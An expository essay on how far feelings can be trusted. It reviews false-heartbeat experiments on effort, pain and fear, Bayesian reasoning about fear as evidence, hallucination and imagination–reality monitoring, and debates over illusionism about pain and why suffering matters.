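In *When your heartbeats cheat your brain*, Iodice, Porciello and colleagues (2019) tested whether false heartbeat sounds change how hard exercise feels. They had 18 men in their twenties cycle for a minute at a time at seven intensities, from 45 to 125 watts, and recorded their heart rates. An hour later the men cycled again at five of these intensities, from 60 to 115 watts, while hearing what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sound matched either their earlier heart rate at the same intensity or their heart rate at the next intensity up or down. After each minute the men rated their effort from 6 (no exertion) to 20 (maximal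 exertion).

Hearing faster heartbeats made the men report more effort at every intensity except the lowest, where the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Hearing slower heartbeats didn't significantly change their ratings at any intensity. The men's real heart rates stayed the same, and none of them reported noticing the trick. Iodice and colleagues suggest that the brain is biased toward overestimating effort because underestimating it is more dangerous. They also argue that if the men had worked out their answers from the sound alone, slower heartbeats should have lowered the ratings. That's a fair point, but the men might have used the sound selectively, believing a fast heartbeat but ignoring a slow one when their legs ached.

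There seems to be no direct replication. The review *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* lists one related study, in which virtual reality made cyclists appear to be riding uphill or downhill. The apparent slope changed their effort and how good or bad they felt to different degrees, depending on how well they could sense their own bodies.

### Can a fast heartbeat make a shock hurt more?

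In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played heartbeats to 34 people for a minute before giving them an electric shock. People rated the same shocks as more intense and more unpleasant after faster heartbeats than after slower ones. As in the cycling experiment, slower heartbeats made no detectable difference compared with people's own heart rate. People's real hearts slowed slightly when they heard the faster beats, as hearts normally do when someone expects pain.

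If the shocks really hurt more, these people weren't wrong about their pain. They would have been wrong only if they had inferred from it that the shocks were stronger.

In a second group of 29 people, Parrotta and colleagues replaced the heartbeats with other sounds, and fast and slow sounds no longer produced different ratings. They conclude that the effect depends on information about one's own body. But fast sounds still raised intensity ratings compared with sounds at the person's own heart rate, so the difference between heartbeats and other sounds is less clear. One reviewer of *Exposure to false cardiac feedback* objected that people may have heard a racing heartbeat as a general sign of danger, as film audiences do, rather than as information about their own hearts.

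Fear shows a similar pattern. In *The influence of false interoceptive feedback on emotional state and balance responses* (2024), 60 young adults stood at the edge of a raised surface while 20 of them heard a fast false heartbeat, 20 a slow one and 20 nothing. The fast-heartbeat group felt more afraid and less stable than the others, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in behavior. The slow heartbeat had no detectable calming effect. Valins and a colleague had earlier tried to reduce people's fear of snakes by playing heartbeats that suggested they weren't afraid. A partial replication, *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, found no significant effect on fear.

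It therefore seems easier to alarm people with false heartbeats than to reassure them, though there are exceptions. *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which slow pulses on the wrist made people less anxious during a stressful social task. In the paper's own experiment, 40 people rated the expressions on faces while a device on one hand pulsed 20% faster or slower than their heart. The pulses had no average effect on the ratings. An effect did seem to build up within each 20-second block, but the researchers looked for this only after finding no average effect.

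These experiments are small, and nearly all rely on ratings, so some people may have changed their answers without feeling any different. But it's quite likely that false information about the heart can make people feel more effort, pain or fear.

### Hunger with nothing missing

Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, proposes a mathematical account of how feelings can come apart from the condition of the body. It starts from how responsive a creature is, meaning roughly how much its actions would change if its internal settings changed slightly. A dead creature has no responsiveness at all. Feeling good is responsiveness rising and feeling bad is responsiveness falling, but only changes that come through internal signals count. These signals include pain receptors, hormones that track energy, and forecasts. For a single signal u, valence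 is:

v = (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

Here λ is the logarithm of responsiveness. The first term is how much λ depends on the signal, and the second is how fast the signal is changing. The body's actual store of energy doesn't appear in the equation, so it affects feeling only by changing the signal.

Suppose, in a simplified version of Balduzzi's model, that responsiveness is proportional to u/(u + 1), where u is the creature's signal of its energy reserve. If something lowers the signal from 1 to 0.5 while the reserve stays full, u/(u + 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.33, λ falls by about 0.4, and the creature feels hungry. If instead the reserve drains while the signal is stuck at 1, the creature feels nothing.

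Balduzzi simulated both cases. The false hunger made the creature less active, and it found less food and began to use up its reserve. Similar cases occur in people. Hormones that signal an empty stomach can make people hungry, and people with long-standing diabetes may stop noticing the warning symptoms of low blood sugar. Phantom pain can occur when something triggers pain signals without any damage. A false heartbeat could work similarly, by changing a person's forecast of what is about to happen to them.

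Feelings in this model become trustworthy only through learning or natural selection. When a simulated body learned to respond to injury in a way that kept it going, injuries came to hurt in proportion to how much they harmed it. When it instead learned to make itself as responsive as possible, an injury felt good at first, and then the body ran out of energy.

The simulations can't show that anything feels hungry. Balduzzi acknowledges that some of the results, including those about false and missing hunger, follow from the definitions and from choices made by hand. But the account is testable. It treats valence as a rate of change, so a pain that lasted while all the signals behind it stayed constant would count against the account.

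### Does fear reveal danger?

People also rely on feelings to judge things outside their bodies. The philosopher Jonathan Mitchell gives the example of a zoo visitor watching a gorilla that seems safely caged. The visitor then sees that the cage door is wide open and is suddenly afraid, and the gorilla now seems dangerous.

Mark Johnston argued in "The Authority of Affect" (2001) that affect can make people aware of value. Mitchell, in *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes*, describes this as the claim that affect is "a sensuous disclosure of value". On Johnston's view, someone who delights in a piece of music is aware of what is appealing about it, and isn't just having a pleasant sensation that the music happens to cause. This awareness is why it makes sense for them to want to hear the music again. A person whom music never moved might know that others admire it, but not what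 its appeal is like.

Christine Tappolet defends a related view, that emotions are perceptions of value. On her view, to fear the gorilla is to perceive it as something to be feared, much as one might see a sign as purple. This doesn't require the concept of danger, so infants and animals can be afraid too. Mitchell agrees that emotions represent things as good or bad, but doubts that they do so the way perception does. On Mitchell's account, the frightened visitor is aware of their own attitude to the gorilla and experiences the danger as provoking that attitude.

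Michael Brady raises a different objection. If you see that a sign is purple, that is normally reason enough to believe it is purple, and you don't look for another. But if you suddenly feel afraid, you look for what is frightening. The zoo visitor immediately checks how close the gorilla is to the door. Brady concludes that an emotion prompts people to search for reasons and isn't itself a reason to think the thing is dangerous.

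This seems right about what fear usually does, but it doesn't show that fear isn't evidence. A smoke alarm makes people look for a fire, and it is also evidence that there is one. Brady could reply that the alarm is only a substitute for better evidence. Once people see burning curtains, or burnt toast, they no longer need to consider the alarm. Once the visitor has taken the open door into account, fear that comes only from seeing the door adds no further evidence. It would add some if the visitor were also reacting to a sign they hadn't consciously noticed, such as a change in the gorilla's posture.

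A search for reasons can also go wrong. Nuttall cites evidence that the men in Valins-type experiments searched each picture for details that would justify their supposed reaction. If so, they found reasons for a false alarm. But Beck and colleagues found the same effect when the heartbeats lasted only five seconds, supposedly too short a time for such a search, so the search probably isn't the whole explanation.

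### Fears that survive better judgment

A person with a phobia of spiders may know that the spider in the bath is harmless and still be terrified of it. Tappolet's view can explain this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. You don't contradict yourself, because you no longer believe that they are unequal. Similarly, the spider can seem dangerous to someone who doesn't believe that it is.

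Critics of this comparison point out that nobody is irrational because the lines still look unequal to them, whereas a phobia does seem irrational. Tappolet answers that emotions can change with experience and training, so we can reasonably expect people to work on their fears. Hardly anyone can train themselves out of the illusion. This explanation is plausible, and it fits with how people treat phobias, by gradually getting used to what they fear.

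Whether or not phobias are irrational, a fear's persistence isn't further evidence of danger. Similarly, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them, but that gives you no new reason to distrust the ruler. Someone who would be equally terrified of any spider also can't use that terror to tell a dangerous one from a harmless one.

### How much should a fear change someone's mind?

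Suppose that 1% of the situations a person meets are dangerous, and that they feel afraid in 90% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the safe ones. In 10,000 situations, 100 will be dangerous and the person will be afraid in 90 of them. They will also be afraid in 990 of the 9,900 safe situations. When they feel afraid, the probability of danger is therefore:

90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The fear makes danger about eight times as likely as before, yet 11 out of 12 of the person's fears are false alarms.

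The same rule applies to someone who sees a man by their bed at night. The table uses invented numbers to compare two fearful people with two people who sometimes hallucinate.

| Experience | How often it occurs when the danger or man is there | How often it occurs otherwise | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fear | 90% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Fear of every spider | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
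| Seeing a man, with frequent hallucinations | 90% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Seeing a man, with rare hallucinations | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |

The person who often hallucinates should trust the sight of a man exactly as much as the person with ordinary fear trusts their fear. The person who rarely hallucinates should trust the sight much more. The calculation depends on how much more often an experience occurs when the thing is there than when it isn't, not on whether the experience is a feeling or a possible hallucination.

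It can still be wise to act on a fear that is probably false. Suppose ignoring a real danger would be 50 times as bad as backing away. If a person feels afraid and the probability of danger is 8.3%, staying has an expected harm of about 4, compared with 1 for backing away, so they should back away. If they feel no fear, the probability is only about 0.1%, so they should stay. The greater harm of ignoring a real danger may be why it is easier to alarm people with false heartbeats than to reassure them.

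Further evidence should change these probabilities. Suppose the person who often hallucinates reaches out, as the patient in Lund did, and feels only air. If that would happen 5% of the time when a man is there and 95% of the time when nobody is, the probability of a man falls from 8% to about 0.5%. But the evidence has to be independent. A frightened person may notice their heart pounding and take this as another sign of danger. If the fear made their heart pound, they are counting the same evidence twice.

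A feeling can also be reliable about some things but not others. Hunger after a day without food is good evidence that a person needs to eat but poor evidence about which vitamins they lack.

We can count injuries without asking whether anyone was afraid, so we can find out how often fear occurs in dangerous situations. We have no such independent check on whether amusement is a reliable sign that a joke is funny, because the only test of a joke is whether it amuses people, or at least people with a good sense of humour. Johnston's view is most convincing for values like funniness. If being funny is partly a matter of being able to amuse people, then amusement is much better evidence that a joke is funny than fear is that a gorilla is about to attack.

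## Why are feelings harder to doubt than sights and images?

A patient may well believe a nurse who says that the man by the bed was a hallucination, but will probably be offended if the nurse says that the pain in their hip isn't really there. Part of the difference is that the first claim is about the world and the second is about an experience. But people also seem to find feelings especially hard to doubt, which has several possible explanations.

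Some of these explanations would give people a good reason for their certainty, while others would only show why they feel it. Someone who hears a church bell may be certain that it is noon. If the bell rings only at noon, they have a good reason. If it rings at random and they have merely come to associate it with noon, they would be just as certain when they were wrong.

### No second witness

A person who sees a man by the bed can check whether he is there by reaching out to him, as the patient in Lund did, or by asking whether anyone else sees him. Nobody can check a headache by asking whether others feel it, so other people can often persuade someone that a hallucination isn't real but can hardly ever persuade them that they don't have a headache.

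People may be so sure of their feelings partly because nobody else can contradict them, as Schwitzgebel suggested about introspection in general. But a lack of contradiction supports a belief only if somebody could have contradicted it. When a woman says she dreamed about Paris, her husband's silence doesn't make her more likely to be right. Nobody else can check visual experiences either, such as whether it *looked* to the patient in Lund as if a man was there.

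Some people also believe in things they don't expect anyone else to perceive. In *A sense of reality*, Farkas (2013) discusses a 1972 study in which the psychiatrist Anton Aggernaes asked 41 people with chronic schizophrenia about several signs that their hallucinations seemed real, such as whether the object existed when nobody was experiencing it. Most of these signs were common, but the patients thought others could have heard their voices in only 29% of cases. A later study put the figure at 24%.

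### What makes an experience seem real?

Farkas says that an experience has a "sense of reality" when the person takes its object to exist independently of the experience. She accepts that a vivid, detailed and stable experience will usually seem real, but she denies that any of these features is necessary. A person may glimpse someone in fog for a second and be sure that somebody was there. Hallucinations can be vague too. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, only 26.5% of patients with schizophrenia who heard voices said that the voices seemed to come exclusively from outside their heads. Few patients relied on loudness or clarity to tell the voices from their own thoughts. They relied more on what the voices said and on being unable to control them.

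In Farkas's view, an experience has to be sensory and outside the person's voluntary control to seem real. But a tune stuck in someone's head meets both conditions, and it doesn't seem to be playing in the room. She thinks the person's other beliefs determine whether such an experience seems real. Her main example is the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy, who heard the roar of a train in a Budapest café. He looked up and nothing was happening. After the fourth train, he realised he was hallucinating, and doctors later found a brain tumour. When he heard the trains again the next day, he didn't look up. Farkas infers that they had stopped seeming real, although they sounded the same.

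This is only one man's memoir, and the trains may have sounded less striking the second time. They may also have still seemed real to Karinthy even though he no longer believed in them, just as two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Farkas's definition rules out this second explanation because it makes seeming real depend on what the person believes.

On either description, Karinthy stopped believing in the trains but not in the roaring. Certainty about a feeling is like his certainty about the roaring. Hardly anyone thinks their sadness would exist if nobody felt it, so sadness doesn't seem real in Farkas's sense, yet it can be very hard to doubt. She describes another patient who heard buses and insulting voices. He reasoned that the buses couldn't be in his head, so they weren't real, and perhaps the voices weren't either. But he then said the voices were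 "pretty real to me". Farkas suggests he may have meant that the experience really happened. If so, he was as sure of the experience as other people are of their feelings.

### Sorting images from sights

People rarely mistake picturing a friend's face for seeing it, even though imagining and seeing rely on overlapping brain processes. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) consider two ways the brain might tell the two apart. It might track what a person intends to imagine and discount the resulting signals, or it might use signal strength, since imagined signals are generally weaker than signals from the eyes.

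This is hard to test by showing people faint pictures repeatedly, because they soon learn that some of the pictures are real. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each person only one trial, and combined the results with computer modelling and brain imaging. They found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, and that people judge something to be real if the combined signal is strong enough.

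Some invented numbers show how the two possibilities differ. Suppose imagining a pattern and seeing a very faint one each add 1 to a signal in the brain. The signal varies randomly from moment to moment, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people say the pattern is real when the signal is above 2.

| | Says it is real, if the brain mixes the signals | Says it is real, if the brain discounts imagined signals |
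|---|---|---|
| No pattern, no imagining | 2% | 2% |
| Imagining only | 16% | 2% |
| Faint pattern only | 16% | 16% |
| Faint pattern and imagining | 50% | 16% |

If the brain mixes the signals, people will sometimes mistake an imagined pattern for a real one. Imagining the pattern will also make them much more likely to say that a faint one is real.

People can also mistake real pictures for mental images. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes an experiment in which C. W. Perky showed people dim pictures of objects while they described those objects. They thought the pictures were their own mental images. Later experiments found that imagery can make people either better or worse at detecting a faint stimulus, so simple addition of imagery and sensory signals probably isn't the whole explanation.

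Strength may also involve more than vividness. David Hume thought people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. *Imagery* objects that people can vividly imagine impossible things, and counts plausibility and controllability, along with vividness, as part of an image's strength.

People also don't seem to know when they have made this kind of mistake. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) found that people's reported confidence in what they had perceived didn't indicate whether the signal was imaginary.

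Strength and lack of control are good reasons to believe in what one sees, because strong signals that a person can't control usually come from outside. Many feelings are also strong and hard to control, but that can't be why people are certain of them, because these cues only help to identify where a signal comes from. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, point out that people use imagination to plan and make decisions, at the risk of mistaking a simulation for reality. Someone planning a walk home might imagine a mugger, and they need to know that nobody is there. If the thought frightens them, their fear is real even though the mugger is imaginary.

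Feelings may even help to make sights seem real. *Presence Is Reality* describes brain scans of people with depersonalization, whose surroundings can seem unreal to them. The scans showed less activity than usual in the amygdala and hypothalamus, which are involved in emotion and bodily regulation, and more in parts of the prefrontal cortex, which may have been inhibiting them. This research is preliminary, and people may instead feel less because their surroundings seem unreal. If feelings do make a room seem real, they help explain why people trust their eyes, but they don't justify that trust, because a hallucinated room could cause the same feelings.

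### Doubting a pain doesn't stop it

A person who decides that the man by the bed is a hallucination may be able to ignore him. But deciding that a toothache isn't real doesn't make it hurt any less, and the person still wants it to stop.

Beliefs can make pain less unpleasant. Diamantis (2021), in *Illusions of Affection*, cites evidence that injuries seem less bad to people who think they control the source. Under hypnosis, some people can feel extreme cold without minding it. In these cases the pain changes, but nobody discovers that it was never there.

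Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, quotes the novelist Philip K. Dick's remark that reality "is that which, when you stop believing in it, doesn't go away". A toothache passes this test, which is a good reason to think it isn't merely a belief that one has a toothache. But the roaring Karinthy heard also passed, since it continued after he stopped believing there were trains. Persistence is therefore a reason to think an experience is occurring, whether it's a feeling or a hallucination.

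Pain also makes people want to act at once, which helps to explain why they don't stop to question it. That urgency can be a good reason to get treatment, but it isn't much of a reason for belief, because someone who hallucinates an attacker may be just as desperate to run away.

### An innate theory of experience

You can probably imagine that your hands are a hallucination, even though you are sure they aren't. It is much harder to imagine that you aren't experiencing red when everything seems to you exactly as it does when you see red. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) suggests this is because people are born with an unconscious theory of how minds work, which represents experiences as states that appearances can't mislead us about.

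Suppose Julie sees a red rose. According to the innate theory, the rose appears to her because she is in an inner state that resembles a red rose more closely than any other state she could be in does. She could be in the same state if there were no rose, so people easily understand how she might hallucinate one.

Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is *having an experience* of a red rose. By the same reasoning, she must be in the state that most resembles that experience. Nothing resembles an experience as closely as the experience itself, so she must be having it. The innate theory therefore implies that nobody can seem to have an experience without having it. It also implies that anyone who has an experience must seem to have it, because every experience perfectly resembles itself.

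Kammerer doesn't think minds really work like this. He argues that people who unconsciously hold this theory of experience would be certain of their experiences whether or not they were right. They would stay certain even if they came to reject the theory, because it operates automatically. He compares it to intuitive physics, which includes the false idea that vacuum cleaners exert a basic force of "sucking".

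This explanation is possible, but Kammerer offers no evidence that it is correct. It also seems to conflict with the survey about Jenny's ankle, though people may have meant only that the ankle was uninjured. A better test would ask people whether Jenny could feel exactly as if she were in pain while feeling nothing. If Kammerer is right, people in every culture should find this hard to make sense of.

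An innate theory can be true, so Kammerer's account wouldn't show that people are wrong to be certain. But if the account is right, the difficulty of imagining a false experience is poor evidence that there aren't any. The innate theory's most doubtful claim is that things appear to us through resemblance. A bank statement can show that an account contains £100 without resembling £100, and it can be wrong. If introspection is more like a bank statement than a picture, the argument about Julie fails.

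The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a different explanation. He starts from ideal agents that become absolutely certain of something whenever they receive sensory input, and he thinks people work somewhat like them. Kammerer objects that this doesn't explain why experiences seem directly present to us, since a person can be certain of a fact without its seeming present. Schwarz agrees, and says he never claimed to explain that.

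Neither explanation is specific to feelings. Kammerer's account is about perceptual experiences, so it applies to the sight of a rose and extends to pain only if pain is a kind of perception. It can explain why people are certain that they are having an experience, but not why they would be more certain of a feeling than of a hallucination.

### Is the awfulness of pain an illusion?

Kammerer is an illusionist, meaning he thinks phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, presents illusionism as an alternative to solving the hard problem. Illusionists have to explain why people are so strongly inclined to believe in phenomenal consciousness, but not how the brain produces it. On a weaker form of illusionism, phenomenal consciousness exists but isn't quite as it seems. Kammerer (2024) says in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that any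 plausible theory on which the mind is physical must include at least this weaker form.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, denies that pain has a private, awful quality that the sufferer knows directly and that is distinct from all of pain's effects, though many philosophers think it does. In his view, pain is an enormously complicated set of reactions in the body and brain, affecting attention, mood, motivation and much else. The brain keeps track of these reactions with a simplified model, which makes them seem like a single, simple quality. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison to icons on a computer screen, where a folder icon helps people organise their files even though there is no little folder inside the computer.

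Galen Strawson objects that "there is no suffering" if this is true, and that nobody has ever caused anyone pain. Frankish replies that he denies only a theory about pain. When Hippocrates argued that epilepsy wasn't a divine affliction, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. Similarly, Frankish accepts that if someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he calls "pain" and very much dislikes. He and Strawson can agree that this state exists and disagree about what it is.

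It's not clear that pain is enough like epilepsy for this reply to work. A seizure can have a hidden cause, and people can recognise a seizure without knowing anything about the cause. Strawson could say that after a punch he recognises the hurting itself and isn't guessing about a hidden process. Frankish would answer that the brain's simplified model makes it seem that way to Strawson. Pointing to examples of pain can't settle who is right.

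Even if Frankish is right, people have no special reason to distrust their feelings, because he thinks the redness they seem to find in their experience of an apple is an illusion in the same way.

### Seeming to seem unpleasant

Diamantis defends a narrower view, on which people really have experiences but are wrong to think that any of them are pleasant or unpleasant. A stop sign looks red to you, and if you reflect on your experience, it also seems to you to look red. Diamantis thinks people can be wrong about how things look to them, as when a sign looks red to someone but seems to them to look green. He calls this a "hyper-illusion" and admits that it is very hard to imagine.

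He thinks it is easier to accept that introspection misrepresents experience in the case of valence. When you eat something repulsive, in his view, the taste itself might be sour and bitter but not at all unpleasant, and introspection misrepresents it as repulsive. Something can't be both red and green, but a taste can be sour and *seem* repulsive without any such conflict, because introspection adds a quality that the taste itself neither includes nor rules out.

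He supports this with evidence that valence can change while a sensation stays the same. In one experiment, people sniffed a mixture of cheddar scent and isovaleric acid after reading either "Cheddar Cheese" or "Body Odour". They found it more pleasant when it was labelled as cheese. In another study, Japanese people liked the smell of dried fish and disliked aniseed, while Germans had the opposite preferences. Diamantis also describes Tanya, a four-year-old who felt a kind of tingling when she burned herself or bit her finger but didn't find it unpleasant.

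These examples suggest that the same sensation can have a different valence or none, but they don't suggest that valence is an illusion. Jacobson would say that the smell really becomes more pleasant, as a shade of red can become brighter without changing its hue. The label may also have changed what people smelled, since the researchers controlled only the chemicals. And if valence is a command to have more or less of an experience, as Barlassina thinks, it can't be an illusion, because commands can't be true or false. Diamantis recognises that his view is probably incompatible with such theories.

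If Diamantis is right, though, a taste can be conscious without having any valence of its own, so it doesn't seem to need affect to be conscious. This is a serious problem for the source claim. A creature that couldn't introspect might taste food without ever finding it delicious. Diamantis doesn't want to deny pain to every creature that can't reflect on its own mind, so he suggests that the awareness involved needn't be very sophisticated.

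### Isn't seeming to suffer bad enough?

One might reply to both Frankish and Diamantis that seeming to suffer *is* suffering. Roger shouted that he wanted his hand out of the ice water, and telling him that it only seemed to hurt would not have comforted him.

Diamantis can agree, because he thinks being in pain consists in having the illusion that one's sensation is painful, and it must appear to anyone who has that illusion that they are in pain ("Illusions are self-intimating!"). On this view, Roger was right that he was in pain and wrong only about which of his mental states was awful. Such a mistake would give nobody a reason to take their pain less seriously.

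Frankish can't answer in the same way, because he denies that any mental state has the private quality that Strawson has in mind. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose theory is close to illusionism, thinks it absurd that someone could experience a feel that doesn't exist. This objection relies on the idea that phenomenal properties can't differ from how they appear, which Beghetto calls "No-Gap" in *The Realist Dilemma*.

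Illusionists respond by distinguishing two senses of "seems", much as Schwitzgebel does. If seeming to suffer means having a feeling of suffering, then nobody can seem to suffer without feeling something. But illusionists think people seem to suffer only in the sense that they are disposed to believe they are suffering and to react as if they were, which doesn't require any further feeling.

This makes illusionism consistent, but many philosophers still find it obviously false. They are more certain that they have felt pain than of any premise in an argument for illusionism. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), Kammerer argues that they can't give the claim that they have felt pain the support their argument needs without assuming that illusionism is false. If he is right about the innate theory, pain would seem obvious to them even if illusionism were true. That weakens their argument, but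 it isn't evidence for illusionism. Illusionists still have to explain how the brain creates such a convincing illusion, and Frankish conceded in 2016 that they could offer only vague sketches. Without a much better explanation, it is reasonable to have more confidence in felt pain than in illusionism.

### Would suffering still matter?

Illusionists also have to explain why pain is bad. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer imagines a man called Piotr who wakes up every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect on him. Most people would say that this hour is terrible because of how it feels.

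Kammerer then imagines Zombie Piotr, whose body and brain do exactly what Piotr's do during the hour. Zombie Piotr judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop, but he feels nothing. Some people will have sympathy for him, but many will think his hour is less bad than Piotr's. If illusionism is true, everyone who has ever had toothache was in Zombie Piotr's position.

Kammerer thinks illusionists have three options:

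- They can say that nothing matters without phenomenal consciousness. Since they think it doesn't exist, they must conclude that nothing is good or bad.
- They can say that phenomenal pain would be bad if it existed, but that other things are bad too. Real pain would then matter, but probably less than people think, and torture and factory farming might not be as bad as they seem. It would be an amazing coincidence if the reactions alone were always exactly as bad as people take phenomenal pain to be.
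- They can deny that phenomenal pain would be bad in itself. They then have to explain why almost everyone thinks it would be, and what makes real pain bad.

Frankish's position is closest to the last of these. He thinks pain is bad because of its effects. It seizes people's attention, disrupts their thoughts, makes them anxious and helpless, and fills them with a desire for relief. He also denies any coincidence. To imagine Piotr's hour, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had and imagines it being worse. If illusionism is true, that pain was a set of reactions, so he is imagining exactly what Zombie Piotr goes through. Zombie Piotr's hour seems less bad only because people imagine it as a few judgments and desires instead of remembering a real pain.

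Frankish then asks us to imagine Piotr with the private, awful quality but none of the reactions. Piotr isn't tense or anxious, can think calmly about pleasant things, doesn't want relief, and doesn't even believe he is in pain. Frankish can't properly imagine this, and he certainly doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality.

Frankish gives a good reason to distrust our intuitions about Zombie Piotr, because nobody can imagine everything that happens in a brain during an hour of agony. But it is just as hard to imagine someone in agony who is perfectly calm, so our intuitions about that case are unreliable too. The calm case may show that pain needs some of these reactions, but it doesn't show that the reactions would be as bad if nobody felt anything.

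Surgery doesn't settle the question either. Kammerer points out that doctors use drugs to prevent conscious pain and worry little about any unconscious pain that might remain in an anaesthetised patient's brain. People who believe in phenomenal consciousness can say that the unconscious pain doesn't matter because it doesn't feel bad, while Frankish can say that it doesn't matter because nothing is seizing the patient's attention or making them want relief. The two answers would differ for a patient who had every reaction to pain, including the belief that they were in agony, but felt nothing. No doctor could tell such a patient from one who was suffering, so both should get pain relief.
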